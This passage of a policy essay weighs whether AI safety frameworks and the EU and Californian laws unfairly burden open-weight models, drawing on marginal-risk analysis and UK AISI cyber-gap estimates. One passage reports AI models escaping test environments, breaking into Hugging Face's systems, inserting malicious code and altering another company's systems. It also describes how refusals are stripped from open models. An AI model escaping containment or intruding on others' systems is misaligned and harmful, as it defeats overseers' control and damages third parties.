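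The suspicion is stronger for legislation. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing and for export controls on frontier models, either of which would bind their open-weight rivals. A company can gain from a rule it sincerely believes is necessary, so the gain doesn't establish its motive. Amodei's July 2026 statement asked for the same mandatory tests for open and closed models, which is consistent with concern about the risk but is also what one would expect from a company that could pass the tests more cheaply.

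Companies can also have a commercial interest in open weights, as Nvidia did when it helped lead a 2026 campaign against restricting them. According to MacCarthy, that campaign was partly why the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models. If it did exclude them, the review burdened only hosted models.

The Seoul commitments don't fit a deliberate bias either. Their security clause covers only unreleased weights, though a text meant to make open release look irresponsible could easily have covered all weights. The evidence suggests that the first frameworks assumed hosted access, but the claim that they were meant to handicap open-weight developers is unproven.

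### What the European and Californian laws require

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of the requirements it places on hosted ones. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the documentation or give other companies the information, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

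Many open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues list much the same duties for developers that release such models under open licences.

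AI Frontiers calls cut-offs of this kind a "regulatory cliff", and the description has some merit, because a developer that trains a slightly larger model can lose its exemption and take on the heavier duties at once. But a developer whose hosted model crosses the same cut-off takes on the same duties. The open-weight developer loses an advantage that it had over hosted competitors below the cut-off.

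The same legal duty can be harder for open-weight developers to carry out than for hosting companies. The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and its wording here doesn't discriminate against open weights. A hosting company can comply quickly by cutting off access, but an open-weight developer can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

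The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, makes more allowance for the difference:

| Subject | How the EU Code treats a downloadable model |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | The developer can use public sources, such as forums, software repositories and reports from users, as well as logs |
| Security of the weights | The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights |
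| Safeguards | They must hold up against attacks such as fine-tuning, in view of how the developer releases the model |
| Staged access | Keeping the weights private at first is one of the measures that a developer may choose |

In their report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues also write that developers can hardly monitor a model that other people run, so the Code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

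The Code doesn't require a company to guard a model file it has already given to the public, which answers one part of the charge that such frameworks favour hosted access. It also waives the security duty for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. That waiver helps hosted companies whose models have fallen behind the leading open-weight ones.

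The Code's requirement on fine-tuning is the hardest one for open-weight models to meet. Refusal training alone could hardly satisfy it for a downloadable model that had reached a dangerous level. The rule also covers hosted models with fine-tuning services, but it affects them differently, again because of what their developers can do after release.

The European rules can also shift responsibility to a company that modifies a model. If its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the company becomes a "provider" with duties of its own, as Tse and colleagues explain, so the original developer doesn't have to answer for everything that others build. This works for companies that register and follow the law, but it does little about an anonymous user who strips out a model's refusals and reposts it. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful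 modifications as unsettled.

California's Senate Bill 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor adds duties for them. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which covers a download as well as an API. The developer's framework must describe how the developer secures *unreleased* weights, so publishing weights doesn't breach the law.

The law does distinguish companies by size. A developer must publish a framework only if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, and has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Smaller developers of such models have lighter reporting duties. The revenue threshold happens to help several open-weight firms. Mistral's annualised revenue of $400 million in early 2026 would have put it below the threshold, while Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are far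 above it.

One clause in the law resembles a test of marginal risk. It excludes from catastrophic risk the danger from information that is already public in much the same form, provided the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. An open-weight developer can therefore cite a textbook but not another company's downloadable model, though that comparison would help it most. The clause also applies to companies that sell hosted access, but they need it less because they can add safeguards.

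SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to what the critics fear. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Open-source advocates objected that nobody could do this for a published model, and legislators narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about weapons and cyberattack risks and left technical measures to companies. This limits how much bias the laws could have inherited from the frameworks. The European power to order a recall and the Californian clause on public information burden open-weight release more than hosted access, and wider liability for what third parties do with a model would burden it even more. But neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires hosted access.

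### How much risk does an open release add?

Whether the extra cost is justified depends mostly on how much danger a release adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk compared with closed models and other existing technology. People who accept that principle still disagree about how to measure that risk.

The most influential method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For any proposed misuse, they ask an analyst to work through six steps:

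1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to anything new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show by itself that open models have made the world more dangerous.

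Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use AI as well, and nobody had shown that malicious users had automated such searches with open models. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because people had already fine-tuned open image models to depict specific victims, the models could run on a phone, and users could easily get around any restrictions. So the method doesn't favour openness as such, and it gives a reason to distrust frameworks that treat "open weights" as a uniform risk.

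The low estimate for software flaws rested on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both look weaker in 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page featured a report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could have exploited the flaws during the delay. This was a researchers' test, but it provides some of the evidence that was missing in 2024.

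A deeper objection is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker's chance of success starts at 10% and each new open-weight model is allowed to raise it by a tenth over the best model already available. After twelve releases the chance is about 31% (0.10 × 1.1¹² ≈ 0.31), even though every developer has kept to the rule. A fixed limit of 15% would have stopped the fifth release.

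The fixed limit also has a weakness. If a developer without any limit publishes a model that gives attackers a 31% chance, a more careful company protects almost nobody by withholding one that gives them 20%. Stoica makes a similar argument about countries in Hall's article, doubting that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The dispute therefore depends on whether one company's restraint changes what attackers can get, and for how long.

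### Four to seven months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack ability (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

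AISI ran two kinds of test. The first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption, with difficulty levels ranging from a technically literate novice to an expert with over ten years' experience. The second used simulated networks. One network requires 32 steps across about twenty machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the older closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

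| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

The result for networks is less certain because AISI has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards had little effect on the tests, since V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and the testers simply asked again.

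Price may matter as much as the delay. AISI estimates that a long run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one Opus run, and so may do well with the weaker model, at least where failed attempts don't raise an alarm.

The estimate doesn't cover biology, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with the American government's testing centre, seemed to support that warning. It placed K3 well below the newest closed models, although Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that K3 scored above GLM-5.2. But in August GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome,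 about four months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. One test on one browser can't establish a general gap, but open-weight developers did catch up quickly on this one.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and patch flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the time this way by giving Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations first.

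This suggests a way to express marginal risk in months. If a developer publishes weights that match the best closed model, attackers get an unprotected version perhaps four to seven months sooner, and defenders lose that time. If the model is weaker in every relevant way than one already available for download, defenders lose almost no time. The calculation is crude, since it ignores price and ease of use, and a closed model with weak safeguards gives defenders less of a lead than the release dates imply. But the difference between the two cases shows why a single answer can't be right for all open-weight developers.

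### Is the extra cost unjustified?

Extra precautions look justified for an open-weight model near the closed frontier in hacking, because a few months are enough to fix many serious flaws and nobody can undo a release that came too early. Requiring the same precautions for a model well behind other downloadable ones would impose a burden with little benefit. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models beyond the closed frontier, standard tests for those level with it, and simplified tests for those well behind. Cumulative risk justifies reviewing these categories regularly, but not treating every release as a frontier model.

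The critics also say that frameworks leave out the safety benefits of openness. The best example is from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but the safeguards on those hosted models blocked it from examining some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall.

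Open weights also benefit research. Thinking Machines Lab observes that scientists learned how shallow refusal training is by studying them. They found, for instance, that suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals, and that the training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Developers of closed models can use these findings to improve their safeguards.

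Most frameworks don't account for such benefits, because their thresholds measure only how much harm a model could enable. The exceptions are Meta's framework and the one by Tse and colleagues, which counts stronger defences as a reason to tolerate more risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks.

If benefits count, though, they should also be marginal, limited to what the new release adds. Hugging Face needed one capable open-weight model, and several already existed. A developer that argues its release adds no danger because similar models are available can't consistently claim full credit for what open models in general do for research. A new model can still offer advantages such as a lower price or better performance in a neglected language, but these are mostly not safety benefits.

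Another common reply to the frameworks is to point to hosted companies' own accidents. MacCarthy cites the Hugging Face intrusion and two other incidents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during a British government test, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's internal systems after a testing firm misconfigured its internet access. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment, though it didn't intrude on anyone else's systems.

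These incidents show that keeping weights private doesn't by itself make a model safe, but they don't show that publishing weights is as safe as hosting. All of them happened in testing, when the people running the model could still stop it, and none involved a criminal with a downloaded copy. They are a good reason to hold both kinds of developer to the same containment standards during tests. Publishing weights adds a further risk, so a framework can reasonably require further evidence.

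So the claim that the extra burden is unjustified holds for some rules and some models. It is strongest where a rule requires a hosting control even though another safeguard would work as well, or requires frontier precautions for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. It is weakest for the developer of the most capable open-weight model.

### Rules that would suit open weights better

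Testing practice, like the frameworks, developed around closed models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation methods suit closed deployment and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four alternatives and checked whether 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 met them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

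This supports the critics' account of where the rules came from but not the remedy they propose. Tests designed for hosted models often understate the risk of open-weight ones, because they measure refusals that an attacker will remove. A developer that adopted Paskov and colleagues' approach would probably have to do more work before release than most do now, but it would have evidence about the risk its model poses, and a regulator would have less excuse to assume the worst.

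Tiered release would give developers more choices than publishing weights or withholding them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want shared standards that specify, for each level of capability, whether a model can be open under current conditions and which safeguards it would need. Developers might release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. The paper points out that OpenAI tested gpt-oss by its own standards and without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. A shared standard would remove the disadvantage that careful open-weight developers now have against careless ones, but it would do less about their disadvantage against companies that sell hosted access.

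Restricted tiers also need enforcement, since one verified user could leak the weights. MacCarthy would bar American platforms and cloud services from hosting models that fail a safety assessment. He accepts that this ban would not reach offshore hosts without international agreement. It could keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users, who depend on the American services, but it would do much less to stop a determined group with its own hardware.

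Companies that sell hosted access have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting it only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each version passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give hosted companies a reason to help develop tests that an open-weight model can pass.

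The bargain offers little to a developer that already publishes its weights, because it protects cooperation between rivals and not the release of weights. A safe harbour from liability would address the complaint in AI Frontiers more directly. A developer could publish its weights without being liable for every later modification if it had tested a retrained version of the model, shown the results to an independent evaluator and stayed below an agreed threshold. The protection would be only as good as the tests, which can miss abilities that someone else later brings out.
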